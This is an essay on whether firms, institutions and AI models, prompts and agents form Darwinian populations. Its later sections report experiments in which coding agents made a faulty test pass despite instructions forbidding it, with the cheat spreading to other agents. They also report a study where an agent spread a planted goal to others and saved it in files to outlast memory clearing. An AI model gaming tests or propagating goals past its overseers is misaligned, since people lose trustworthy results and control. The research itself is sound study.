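Simple handmade artifacts, such as hooks, small boats and some musical instruments, probably come closest to forming a Darwinian population when their makers copy particular finished objects, choosing the ones that work best. The resemblance is stronger if many makers work separately, because one workshop's mistake can then spread or disappear without everyone adopting it at once. Even these artifacts are seldom paradigm cases, because makers correct mistakes and try out improvements.

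Plans can also come close to forming a Darwinian population if people copy them independently. Hundreds of knitters can copy a pattern from one another, along with a misprint in its stitch count. If they copy one version more often because it makes a better sock, the pattern sheets vary, reproduce and differ in fitness because of their content, even though the socks don't reproduce.

Standard components are copied even more faithfully, but this does not make them good candidates for Darwinian populations. A screw has to fit existing threads, so almost any small change makes it useless, and standards leave little variation for selection to work on.

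Cars built by a single company from a central plan are further still from being a Darwinian population. Engineers can learn from breakdowns and design a much better model without copying any of the cars on the road. But if a rival company buys one of those cars, takes it apart and builds its own version, the car it bought is a parent of the new one.

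## Firms and other institutions

Firms, churches, universities and ministries mostly last and grow, or shrink and close, and few have anything one could call offspring. A company that takes apart a rival's car may produce a new car without producing another company. Legislators do copy laws from other countries, but even laws mostly change by amendment, which alters an existing law without creating a second one. If selection requires reproduction, it is not obvious what it could act on here.

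### Routines and the firms that carry them

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter compared genes to a firm's routines, meaning its regular ways of doing things such as producing, hiring and setting prices. In their theory, a firm keeps its routines, and its managers look for better ones mainly when profits are poor. Firms with routines that suit the market make money and expand, so those routines come to account for more of the industry.

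In *The Firm as an Interactor*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) try to make the comparison literal. They define a routine as an organisation's disposition to produce a sequence of behaviour in response to cues. A routine is distinct from the behaviour itself, since a firm that closes for the weekend still has its routines on Sunday. It also differs from a habit that many employees share, because it depends on how each person's own habits fit together with those of others. In a restaurant, for example, a waiter's order prompts the cook to start, and the cook's call prompts the waiter to return.

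Routines replicate when employees change jobs, when consultants take a method from one client to the next, and when managers build a second plant like the first. In each case the old routine helps cause the new one and is the source of their similarity, and there are then two routines instead of one. Hodgson and Knudsen concede that routines are much less durable than genes and that people copy them less accurately. Organisations may also be worse at imitation than individuals, whose ability to notice what matters in other people's behaviour evolved over millions of years.

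Firms themselves are interactors, the wholes whose dealings with their environment affect which replicators leave more copies. Hodgson and Knudsen write p(i, j) for the probability that i will expire if j does. For a firm w to be an interactor, p(r, w) must be close to 1 for each of its routines r, and it is, because the routines disappear when the firm closes. If x is a person or another firm, p(x, w) and p(w, x) must both be close to zero. Employees usually take their personal habits with them when a firm closes, so these habits are not parts of the firm in this sense. A team within the firm usually breaks up when the firm closes, so it is not an interactor.

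The requirement that p(w, x) be close to zero excludes many small businesses, so the definition fits large companies better. For example, if a village bakery closes when its only baker dies, p(w, x) is close to 1, although the baker is a person and not one of the bakery's routines.

Economists also use "selection" for two different processes. Suppose a town has ten bakeries, of which four make their dough the night before and six make it in the morning. If three of the six close, the share with the overnight routine rises from 40 to 57 percent without any copying. Hodgson and Knudsen call this subset selection. If three new bakeries then open and copy the overnight routine, its share rises to 70 percent, which they call successor selection. The result is the same if one of the overnight bakeries opens three branches and copies its own routine. Routines form a Darwinian population only if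 firms copy them in one of these ways, so closures alone are not enough.

Firms don't have to reproduce to be well adapted. Godfrey-Smith discusses a biological parallel in his reply to Sterelny (in Dennett and colleagues). Bullhorn acacias grow hollow structures that house ants, and the ants guard the tree. The combination is well adapted, but it doesn't reproduce as a unit. The trees and ants reproduce separately, and a young tree's ants need not descend from those on its parent. Godfrey-Smith explains the combination by evolution in two populations, each part of the other's environment. He thinks it is a mistake to apply the term "units of selection" to things that do not reproduce.

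A firm could become well adapted in much the same way, by combining routines, tools and skills that each have their own history elsewhere. The partners may also harm each other. One ant species removes nearly all the buds of its host acacia, effectively sterilising the tree. Similarly, a reporting procedure can spread between firms through the consultants who sell it, even if it wastes employees' time.

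### When managers redesign a routine

Managers keep and copy routines, but they also change them deliberately while the firm is running, as if an animal could rewrite its genes based on experience. In *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, Hodgson accepts that a firm's acquired characteristics can alter its routines but thinks it misleading to call this Lamarckian. He and Knudsen argue that Lamarckism and Darwinism are compatible, and that if social evolution were Lamarckian, it would also have to be Darwinian.

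Their reply is a form of generalised Darwinism, which holds that the principles of variation, inheritance and selection apply to any system that has them, and that researchers in each field must work out the details. Routines may vary because of accidents, experiments or deliberate design. *How to Generalize Darwinism* contrasts this position with the "continuity hypothesis" of the economists Ulrich Witt and Christian Cordes, who hold that Darwinian theory helps to explain the evolved minds that people bring to economic life, but that economies then change in ways of their own.

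Hodgson and Knudsen are right that redesign doesn't rule out selection, but Scholz and Reydon (2013), in *On the Explanatory Power of Generalized Darwinism*, question the approach over how much selection explains. Suppose ten warehouses take an average of 10 hours to fill an order. If every manager reorganises the work and saves two hours, the average falls to 8, although no routine has spread. Now suppose instead that five warehouses take 8 hours and five take 12, and the slow ones copy the fast ones. The average again falls from 10 to 8, but entirely through copying. Both cases fit the general principles, so the principles can't show how much of an improvement is due to selection.

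Redesigning a firm's routines is sometimes a form of selection. If a manager compares three plants and makes the other two copy the best one's routine, that routine has two offspring. Hodgson and Knudsen call this internal selection, in which the manager's judgment of what works replaces selection by the market. But if the manager designs a new procedure and introduces it in all three plants, it may have no parent among the old routines.

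Hodgson and Knudsen also accept that generalised Darwinism does not apply if people alter routines so much as they pass them on that there is no meaningful replication. Whether this happens, they say, is an empirical question. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman think this is seldom a problem, because selection among organisations acts on deeply embedded rules that last. For example, a firm may revise its sales targets every quarter and still make decisions the way its founders did.

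### Lasting and growing instead of reproducing

Perhaps institutions can evolve without having offspring. Lewens quotes Darwin's remark that a tribe with many loyal and courageous members "would be victorious over most other tribes", and Darwin considered this natural selection. The winners might found new tribes, but they might also just grow while the losers disappear.

Godfrey-Smith considers a case of the second kind. The Nuer and the Dinka are herding peoples in what is now South Sudan, and in the nineteenth century the Nuer expanded at the expense of the Dinka. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson had treated this as selection between groups. Godfrey-Smith regards it as a marginal case, because it involves the growth of one group rather than the reproduction of groups. He accepts that persistence can also lead to novelty, since a group that lasts can turn into a different kind of group,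 but he calls this "a weaker link" than the one between reproduction and novelty.

Dennett replies that Godfrey-Smith gives no grounds for calling it weaker. His example is the undergraduate student body at Tufts University. The student body of 2006 becomes that of 2007 and then 2008, as some students leave and others arrive. It keeps some characteristics, loses others and gains new ones, without having offspring. He makes the same point about the chemistry that came before life, where persistence and growth made further improvements more likely.

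Godfrey-Smith's own account of how selection creates new things supplies the missing reason, because copying increases the number of places where an improvement can occur. Suppose a bakery with the overnight routine has a 1 percent chance each year of finding a further improvement. If one such bakery outlasts all its rivals, the chance that it finds the improvement within ten years is about 10 percent. If ten bakeries have copied the routine, the chance that at least one of them finds it in that time is about 63 percent.

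Copies also make experiments safer. If a lone survivor replaces its routine with a worse one, the old routine may be lost for good, but if ten bakeries share the routine and one replaces it, the other nine still have it. Persistence without copying also uses up variety. If half the bakeries in a group of 64 close every decade and none opens, one is left after 60 years. The survivor may be the best of the original 64, but selection has not helped to produce a better one.

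Growth is an intermediate case. A bakery ten times the size has more bakers who might think of an improvement, but if they all follow one procedure, they can try only one version at a time. If its branches can differ and copy one another, the branches' routines reproduce. The expansion of the Nuer may be similar. When outsiders join a group and learn its customs, the group grows without reproducing, but its customs are copied.

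The student body also depends on copying. In a four-year college, about a quarter of the students are new each autumn, and they learn many of its customs from the others, so a tradition can continue after all the current students have left. Dennett's example therefore shows that a whole can keep its features as its members change, without having daughters, but not that it can do so without any reproduction inside it.

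### Customs that people have no choice about

The bakers and students discussed so far were free to decide what to copy. In *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999), Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin objected that theories of cultural evolution treat societies as collections of individuals who pick up items from one another. This leaves out power and social structure, which they thought explained much of how societies change. According to Cofnas, the anthropologist William Durham had similarly accused Boyd and Richerson in 1991 of a "radical individualism" that overlooks how often some people impose customs on others.

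The sociologist W. G. Runciman replied in *Culture does evolve* that evolutionary theory can combine general explanations with the histories of particular cases, for cultures as well as species. Fracchia and Lewontin (2005) were not persuaded, as they explained in *The Price of Metaphor*. Runciman's point answers the objection that a general theory must ignore history, but it doesn't show that the copying of items explains the changes that Fracchia and Lewontin attribute to power.

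Imposing a custom can still be a way of reproducing it, though power can weaken or remove several of the conditions for selection. Suppose a government likes one town's fire drill and orders 99 other towns to adopt it. The drill then has 99 offspring, and Hodgson and Knudsen count laws among the ways that routines spread. But if ministers picked the drill because the mayor was a friend, its success has little to do with its own character, as when everybody copies the chief's hook. Once all 100 towns have the same drill, selection has no variation to act on. And the drill has no parent if officials wrote it without looking at any town's.

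Stoelhorst (2008), in *Generalized Darwinism From the Bottom Up*, makes the related criticism that evolutionary theories of the firm take firms for granted and use routines to avoid describing how the individuals inside them behave. Knowing that a routine spread through a company does not tell us whether staff adopted it because they liked it or because they feared for their jobs.

Godfrey-Smith replies to Fracchia and Lewontin that a process that begins among members of a population "may give rise to something else". Drawing on work by Kenneth Reisman, he suggests that cultural items behave less like a population as a society becomes more structured and its power relations more unequal. For example, independent bakers might copy each other's methods for decades until one buys out the rest and issues a manual. The manual may contain methods that spread by selection, but later changes to it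 depend on who runs the company.

Dennett compares this to the evolution of many-celled organisms. The cells of a body descend from cells that lived alone and competed with one another. They still divide and vary, but the body restricts their competition, except when they become cancerous. Godfrey-Smith calls this change de-Darwinizing. The idea explains how selection could have been important early in an institution's history and much less so later. But accepting it means conceding a good deal to Fracchia and Lewontin, since much of the social change they had in mind took place in societies that were already highly unequal.

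If selection weakens among the members of a group, it might become stronger among groups. Conformity helps keep groups distinct, and Abrantes adds that punishing rule-breakers does too. Whole groups might then become Darwinian individuals, much as bodies did. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* traces the comparison between societies and organisms to Plato's *Republic* and Hobbes's *Leviathan*. However, bodies evolve because there are many of them and they reproduce. If a state makes its citizens alike but never founds another state, it suppresses the Darwinian population within it without becoming a member of a new one.

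### Colonies, franchises and ministries

Some institutions do found others. The Hutterites, a Christian group in North America, live in farming colonies whose members share their property. When a colony gets too big, some of its members leave to start a new one. Dennett cites these colonies as groups that reproduce rather than merely grow. A franchise company also multiplies, by licensing other people to open shops that follow its methods. When a new government reorganises a ministry, the ministry usually doesn't produce another one in either of these ways.

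| Condition | Hutterite colony | Franchise shop | Reformed ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Colonies can differ in their customs | Head office allows only small differences | Its procedures differ before and after the reform |
| Parents | The colony that divided | An older shop, if the new one copies it | None |
| Heredity | Members bring their customs with them | High if the new shop copies the old one closely | It resembles its earlier self, but has no offspring |
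| Differences in reproduction | Some colonies may divide sooner or more often | People may copy some shops more than others | None |

The colonies meet the minimal conditions as long as differences in their customs affect how often they divide. Franchise shops meet them only if new shops take their features from particular older ones. If every shop is instead set up from the same head-office manual, the shops have no offspring, just as hammers made from one mould have none.

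Godfrey-Smith uses three further measures for collectives such as these. One is the bottleneck, or how narrow a stage each new individual starts from. A human being begins as one cell, so a mutation in that cell can affect the whole body. A daughter colony begins with many people, and an idea held by only one family may never reach the others. A franchise can have a much narrower bottleneck, so one altered sentence in the manual can change how everyone in a new shop works.

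Another measure is how far reproduction is limited to specialized parts, such as eggs and sperm. In a centrally run franchise, the specialized part is head office. If the staff of one shop find a better way to serve customers and nobody adds it to the manual, the improvement will probably disappear when the shop closes. The third measure is integration, meaning how much the parts depend on each other and work as a whole. A ministry may be more integrated than a Hutterite colony and still not reproduce.

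A minister can merge departments, replace the staff and rewrite every procedure, and there will still be only one ministry. Its procedures can reproduce even though the ministry cannot. If twelve other countries copy a health ministry's vaccination schedule, the schedule has twelve offspring.

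## AI models, prompts and agents under the same conditions

A computer can copy an AI model exactly, even through a thousand successive copies, so the common objection that people copy too inexactly for selection to work doesn't apply to AI models. By contrast, a country that copies another's vaccination schedule will probably change a few dates to suit its own clinics. But developers also redesign AI models on purpose, and often build one model out of several others.

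A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions. Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model's weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them. Distillation trains one model on the output of another. A system prompt is a set of instructions for how a model should behave, supplied before any task. An agent is a running model that can take actions, such as opening files or sending messages.

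| Candidate | What varies | What it inherits | Parents | What counts as reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Nothing, among copies of one file | Every number | One | Someone copies the file |
| Fine-tuned model | Weights and behaviour | The earlier model's weights, somewhat changed | One, or several after a merge | Someone makes a new model from it |
| Developer's next model | Weights, design and training data | Methods and data, sometimes weights or behaviour | Often unclear | The old model's own features affect the new one |
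| Prompt | Wording | Wording | One or more | Someone copies or rewrites it |
| Running agent | What it has seen and done | Whatever memory or notes it receives | One, if it receives any | A second agent starts from the first one's memory or notes |
| Habit | Whether and how agents do something | A method, or only a willingness | Often several | An agent adopts it from another |

### Perfect copies of a weight file

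Suppose 100 computers hold copies of the same model. Heredity is perfect, but there is no variation. If people make fifty new copies from one computer's file and none from the others, all 150 files will still be identical. That one file has left more copies than the others, but not because of anything in it.

Selection can begin once there are two different models. If people make three copies of each file of model A and two of each file of model B, A will take over just as barbed hooks did. Errors in copying hooks occasionally produced a useful notch, but model files are copied perfectly, so selection can only spread existing improvements until somebody changes a file. New variants of AI models come mostly from training.

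Most copies of a model are also never copied themselves. Thousands of people may download a file from one server without anyone copying theirs. The server's file is a parent, unlike a factory's mould, because it is the same kind of thing as its copies. But a user's change will spread only if that user shares the changed model.

### Fine-tuned models and their siblings

Many developers share their models on the website Hugging Face and often record which model they started from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these records to build family trees from 1.86 million models. One tree begins with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model had eighteen children, only two of which had children of their own. Some other trees are nearly 40 generations deep.

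These models vary, have known parents and leave very different numbers of offspring. To see how closely models resemble their parents, Laufer and colleagues compared their metadata, such as licence, languages and task. Relatives were more alike than models picked at random, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like their parent.

Random changes would make sibling models differ more from each other than from their parent. Suppose a model has 20 labels, and two of them change at random in each of its children. Each child differs from its parent in two labels, but two children differ from each other in nearly four on average. If the same two labels change in the same way in both children, the children match each other but still differ from their parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes in model families are fast and directed.

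The changes to particular labels support this. About 15 percent of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent, and 23 percent had a different task. Laufer and colleagues found a ranking of licences, broadly from restrictive commercial ones to permissive ones, that predicted the direction of 84 percent of the licence changes. If licences changed at random, no ranking could predict much more than half. Developers also tended to list fewer languages for a child model than for its parent, often only English, and the child's documentation was about half as long.

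Laufer and colleagues treat the metadata as the models' DNA, but replacing a licence label doesn't change a model's weights. Software also generates some of the documentation, so sibling models may look alike because their developers used the same tool. The study is therefore good evidence about how developers describe their models, but much weaker evidence about how faithfully models inherit abilities.

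It also doesn't show selection. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the shift towards English reflects market pressure, but comparing children with their parents measures only transmission bias, the second term of the Price equation. To find selection, researchers would have to check whether English-only models have more children than multilingual ones, which the same records might allow.

The family comparisons leave out merged models and unrecorded descent. The second gap is large, since Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that over 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

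### Merged models and blending

A merged model has two or more parents, which Laufer and colleagues compare to sexual reproduction. But a child inherits genes intact, while merging usually averages the parents' weights. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, argues that averaging revives Jenkin's problem. If only one of four parents has learned something useful, the average contains a quarter of the change to that parent's weights.

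Keeping a quarter of the weight change from fine-tuning doesn't necessarily keep a quarter of the skill, because a model's behaviour is not proportional to its weights. Gilestro fine-tuned three specialists from one small model, for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and then merged them. On easy tasks, the merged models got 65 percent of the answers right overall, against 59 percent for the best specialist. On harder tasks with a larger model, averaging scored 41 percent, no better than the best specialist, while keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 50 percent. Averaging therefore weakens some skills badly but hardly affects others.

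Merging works worst when the parents do the same thing in incompatible ways. Gilestro trained pairs of models to respond to "sort this list" in opposite orders. Each parent scored 23 to 25 percent on these questions, while the merged models scored 2 to 16 percent. No useful list is halfway between ascending and descending order, just as no method is halfway between tying a knot and using glue. Models trained on unrelated tasks, however, merged better the longer they trained.

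Gilestro also followed three lines of models for six generations. Each model started from its parent's weights and learned a new skill, so it inherited what the parent had learned. When every model had to merge with a model from another line each generation, accuracy fell from 65 to 27 percent. Lines that never merged reached 80 percent, and lines that could refuse a bad merge reached 79 percent.

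Every line continued whatever its score, so there was inheritance without selection. Gilestro then added selection by replacing the worst line with a copy of the best after each generation. The average score rose faster at first, but the final scores were about the same because every line eventually learned all six skills even without selection.

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, found that the gain from merging models is related to how similar the parent models are. Repeated merging can stop producing improvements, and they report that using similarity to choose which models to merge helps to avoid this.

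Merging makes it unusually easy to measure degrees of parenthood. Bin Adil and Aamir use a sample of a model's weights as its fingerprint. Because nearly all merging methods add weights in fixed proportions, a merged model's fingerprint mixes its parents' fingerprints in the same proportions. If a model is 70 percent A and 30 percent B, A gets credit for 0.7 of an offspring and B for 0.3. No one could calculate such shares for a hook whose carver had studied two others. These shares measure only contributions to the weights, so the parent with the smaller share might still have the larger effect on a particular skill.

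Researchers sometimes discard information about a model's parents. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the most downloaded parent of each merged model, so that a model with four parents doesn't appear four times. This is sensible for counting merged models, but it would exaggerate the fitness of popular parents and make a network of descent look like a tree.

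### Learning from another model's output

In distillation, a new model learns from an older model's outputs, much as a carver can learn from finished hooks. The new model doesn't need to receive any of the older one's weights. If the older model's peculiarities appear in the new one because of this training, the older model is a parent.

A distilled model can have a second parent that supplied its original weights. The company DeepSeek made some of its models by further training models from the Qwen and Llama families. *TokenPrint* (2026) puts these in groups of their own because their ancestry differs from that of other DeepSeek models.

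Distillation passes on common behaviour more reliably than rare behaviour. Suppose a model produces a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 outputs. If the next model learns from 200 outputs, there is a 98 percent chance that none of them contains it. Gilestro measures this loss with H, the probability that two randomly chosen outputs are of different kinds. If each generation learns only from *n* outputs of the last, and reproduces their proportions exactly, the expected diversity after *t* generations is

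H_t = H_0 (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

where H_0 is the diversity at the start. With 200 outputs per generation, about 37 percent of the original diversity remains after 200 generations. Biologists use the same formula for genetic drift.

Fresh data from outside the line can prevent most of the loss. If each generation trains on *m* new real examples, and these are a small part of its training set, the line keeps about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of its diversity. One example per generation preserves two thirds and ten preserve 95 percent, however many of the previous model's outputs are in the training set. Preserving a particular rare skill takes far more real examples, because some of them must include that skill. New improvements usually start out rare, so a line of models that learn only from each other may lose them before selection can make them common.

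### Working out descent from behaviour

Many developers don't record a model's parents, so researchers try to infer them from what models do. *PhyloLM* (2024) compares the next words that models produce in the same contexts, treating each context as a gene and each possible continuation as a version of that gene. *LLM DNA* (2025) uses whole answers instead, giving 305 models the same 600 questions and converting each model's answers into a short list of numbers.

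These lists are good for identifying related models. In a test with 83 documented pairs and 83 random ones, the method classified over 90 percent correctly, while guessing that models from the same organisation are related was right 59 percent of the time. The researchers also built a family tree that put Llama 2 before Llama 3 and roughly matched the order in which models came out, although the method did not use release dates.

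However, *LLM DNA* defines one model as having evolved from another if their behaviour differs by less than a set amount. This difference is the same in both directions, so a parent would also have evolved from its child, and two models that independently came to behave alike would count as relatives. It doesn't measure the amount of training well either. Fine-tuning a model on ten maths problems moved it 0.69 units from its starting point, while fine-tuning it on 10,000 moved it only 0.80.

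A tree can also leave out one of a model's parents. *LLM DNA* places Qwen models distilled by DeepSeek near other Qwen models, which correctly reflects the origin of their weights but doesn't show what they learned from DeepSeek. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) explains that an earlier test based on models' predictions can detect whether two models are related, but not which came first. Another method, MoTHer, can determine the order but needs the models' weights. Researchers therefore have better evidence of descent for models with public weights than for cornets or folk tales.

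### A developer's next model

If a company trains each new model from scratch, the old weights contribute nothing to the new ones, so a series of releases is not enough to make a line of descent. If the new model uses the same code, data and training methods, those have been copied, and the old model is more like an earlier hammer from the same factory than a parent. But if the old model wrote some of the new one's training data, it could pass on its peculiarities, and it would be a parent.

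Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, argues that selection acts on whole trained models and their lineages, and that training is part of each model's development. The models form a Darwinian population if they vary, inherit substantial structure from earlier models, and are more likely to serve as a starting point for later models when they perform well. Dalla Riva thinks these conditions are more plausible for small models in controlled experiments than for commercial ones.

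Dalla Riva counts a training recipe and a dataset, as well as weights, among the things a model can inherit. This seems too broad, because if only the recipe is passed on, the recipe has reproduced rather than the model. Even when weights are passed on, there is no selection if each model replaces the one before, as when an engineer revises a plan. Rival companies could change this by distilling one model into several new ones.

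*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) instead applies the idea of selection inside training, calling gradient descent the most salient selection pressure in building today's most powerful systems. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in small steps that reduce its errors. This is selection only in a loose sense, because a single set of weights changes and nothing reproduces, so Dalla Riva is right to compare gradient descent to development.

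*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) has a similar problem. It lists modified models or agents as the counterpart of offspring, but a developer who edits the only version of an agent produces no offspring, just as a minister who reforms a ministry produces none.

### Prompts in a simulated market

Prompts are easier to study because people can read them and give different ones to the same model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) described populations of 20 agents that did difficult arithmetic for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts.

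Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors and had the model write a variation on that survivor's prompt for a new agent. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had any information about the payment rules.

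In the first market, an agent had to get 80 percent of its answers right to break even. In the second, an agent that used the starting average of 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that used 160 tokens could last until the seventeenth.

A third, neutral condition had no money. The program removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with agents whose prompts were variations on those of randomly chosen others. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with these average results:

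| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Share of agents in largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37 to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens cost money | 37 to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| No selection | 38 to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the first market, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. The neutral rise may have occurred because the model tended to make prompts more elaborate as it rewrote them, though the ten neutral runs varied enough that it could also have been chance. Either way, the effect of selection is better judged by comparing the final scores, 94 in the first market and 67 in the neutral condition, than by the whole 57-point rise. Chance would not readily explain that difference in scores.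 The first market's higher token use was not clearly different from the neutral result, so Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute it to selection.

In the second market, selection probably worked against the rewriting. Prompts there came to include phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", and accuracy collapsed although nobody had rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes but cost less to run, and the prompts that spread were those that kept agents solvent.

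Two thirds of the founding lineages disappeared in the neutral condition, where survival was random, so the loss of lineages in a market is not enough to show selection. But in eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every final agent descended from one founder. This never happened in the neutral runs, although they replaced almost exactly as many agents per round. The market that fined wrong answers lost more lineages than the neutral condition, even though it replaced fewer than half as many agents.

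These prompts clearly formed a Darwinian population. Each new prompt had one parent, some prompts left more offspring because of their wording, and offspring resembled their parents enough for selection to change the average. The rewriting was undirected, even if it was biased, because the model had no information about what the market rewarded. The population consisted of prompts rather than models, since the weights never changed. The design resembles an evolutionary algorithm, as Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge, so it shows that prompts can evolve this way but not how often they do. People who write prompts at work usually know what they want, and may combine lines from several earlier prompts.

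### Agents that hand over their notes

Starting two agents with the same model and prompt doesn't make the second the offspring of the first, because nothing the first agent does affects the second. If a developer instead copies the first agent's entire memory into the second, the second starts where the first left off, and the first is clearly its parent. Passing on written notes is an intermediate case.

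In experiments published in November, Vaid (2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*) measured how much notes pass on. Agents got programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would always fail, and their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, while a cheating agent made the test pass.

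After seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated if the first agent had seen the cheat and 32 percent if it had seen no earlier work. Seeing the cheat therefore raised the same agent's later cheating by 38 percentage points but its successor's by only 7, so an agent's habits can be strong and still have very low heredity.

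### Stories and habits that spread between agents

Stories and habits can also pass directly between agents. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez and colleagues looked for cultural attractors by giving a language model a story and a task to do with it, then giving the resulting story to the next model, and so on down a chain. As in the drumming experiment, each story in a chain has exactly one successor, so selection plays no part.

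Even a chain that ends at an attractor can involve reproduction. Suppose two stories differ in length by 1,024 words and each retelling halves the difference. After one step, each new story still clearly resembles its own parent, but after ten steps the stories differ by one word. Heredity is substantial at each step but almost absent over the whole chain. Selection could still work on the stories if readers strongly preferred some versions, but it would have to act quickly. There would be no heredity at all only if the first retelling removed every difference, as with the lecturer's misspelling.

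Vaid's experiment is more informative than these chains because one cheat could affect many agents. When the shared record contained only honest work, 4 percent of agents cheated, compared with 94 percent when it contained an accepted cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, while other agents did so 2 percent of the time.

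This looks like reproduction, since cheating became more likely after an earlier cheat, often after just one. For one OpenAI model, adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 17 to 58 percent. Some cheats also spread better than others. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

But cheating often began without a parent cheat to copy. In new teams with an empty record, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Seeing six honest teammates fail also raised cheating from 0 to 14 percent. In the experiment where Vaid compared the agents' code, every cheating agent had written its own code.

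Like the star in the drawing game, an earlier cheat may therefore work mainly as permission to do something the agent already knows how to do. Vaid found that agents copied a cheat less often when the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance, which supports this interpretation. But the agents also seem to have learned a method. Showing lone agents a working cheat, with no information about who wrote it or whether anyone had accepted it, raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

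Whether this is reproduction depends partly on how finely we describe the habit. If the only variants are cheating and not cheating, agents tend to resemble those whose work they saw, and cheating can count as a habit with one or several parents. But selection can't produce much from two variants. It could produce more if different methods of cheating also passed from agent to agent. We could test this by showing half the agents code that returns the expected answer without computing it, and the other half a cheat that edits the test file. If each group mostly used the method it saw, the methods would be reproducing. If both groups used the same mixture of methods, the earlier cheats would only have made agents more willing to cheat.

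*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a stronger case. The researchers gave one agent an idea or goal through its system prompt, and that agent persuaded others to adopt it through ordinary messages. Agents also wrote the idea into files, which preserved it after their working memory was cleared. The idea existed in more than one form and, like a virus, depended on its hosts to copy it. It didn't spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas.

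Here the content itself passes from agent to agent, so reproduction is much more plausible than in the cheating experiments. But an idea can spread widely without evolving by selection. For selection to occur, versions of the idea must also differ in how many agents they persuade, and agents must pass on the version they received instead of composing their own.

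## Human control over how AI systems vary and reproduce

In the simulated market, a program selected which prompts to copy based on each agent's profits. Elsewhere, people usually make that choice. Companies decide which models to develop further and which to withdraw, and users decide which to download and modify. If selection were Darwinian only when nobody directed it, few AI systems could belong to a Darwinian population, however well they met the other conditions.

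Darwin did not see human control as an obstacle to selection. *On the Origin of Species* starts with methodical selection, in which breeders pair animals to produce a trait they want. It then covers unconscious selection, in which people breed from the animals they like best and end up changing the breed, before turning to natural selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that human intentions make no difference to natural selection as Lewontin defined it.

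If the calm dogs in a kennel have more pups than the fierce ones, and pups take after their parents, calm dogs will become more common. This happens whether the owner preferred the calm dogs or the fierce ones kept injuring each other. People selected fishhooks in this way from the start, since carvers chose every hook they copied.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich were answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions and that natural selection will therefore shape them much as it shapes animals. They accept that the conditions hold but not what Hendrycks infers from them. Their argument has four steps:

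1. AI systems vary, people copy some more than others, and new systems resemble the ones they came from. AI development therefore meets Lewontin's conditions.
2. Those conditions are minimal, and the populations that meet them range from paradigm cases to marginal ones.
3. The more foresight directs how things vary and which of them reproduce, the further a population is from the paradigm cases.
4. Foresight directs both in AI development, so it is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild.

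Domestication here means human control of reproduction, which comes in degrees. House cats are at best partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Animals that regain control of their reproduction have gone feral. On this view, AI systems are still fully domesticated. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models.

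The third step groups together two kinds of foresight that have different effects. Foresight about variation leaves less for selection to explain, because engineers who understand a system can make a large improvement in one go, as carvers did when they set out to make somewhere to tie the bait. Foresight about selection need not do so, because none of Godfrey-Smith's five measures depends on who does the selecting. A population of dogs in a kennel can score high on all five: pups resemble their parents, dogs differ, only some of them breed, a slightly calmer dog suits the owner slightly better, and the owner chooses dogs for their own qualities.

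Boudry and Friederich think guiding selection matters more than guiding variation, which is right for their purpose of predicting which traits will spread. Breeders can favour docility, whereas unsupervised selection would tend to favour self-preservation and the pursuit of resources. But whether people control a population is a separate question from how good an example of a Darwinian population it is. Dogs already form a Darwinian population while people control their breeding.

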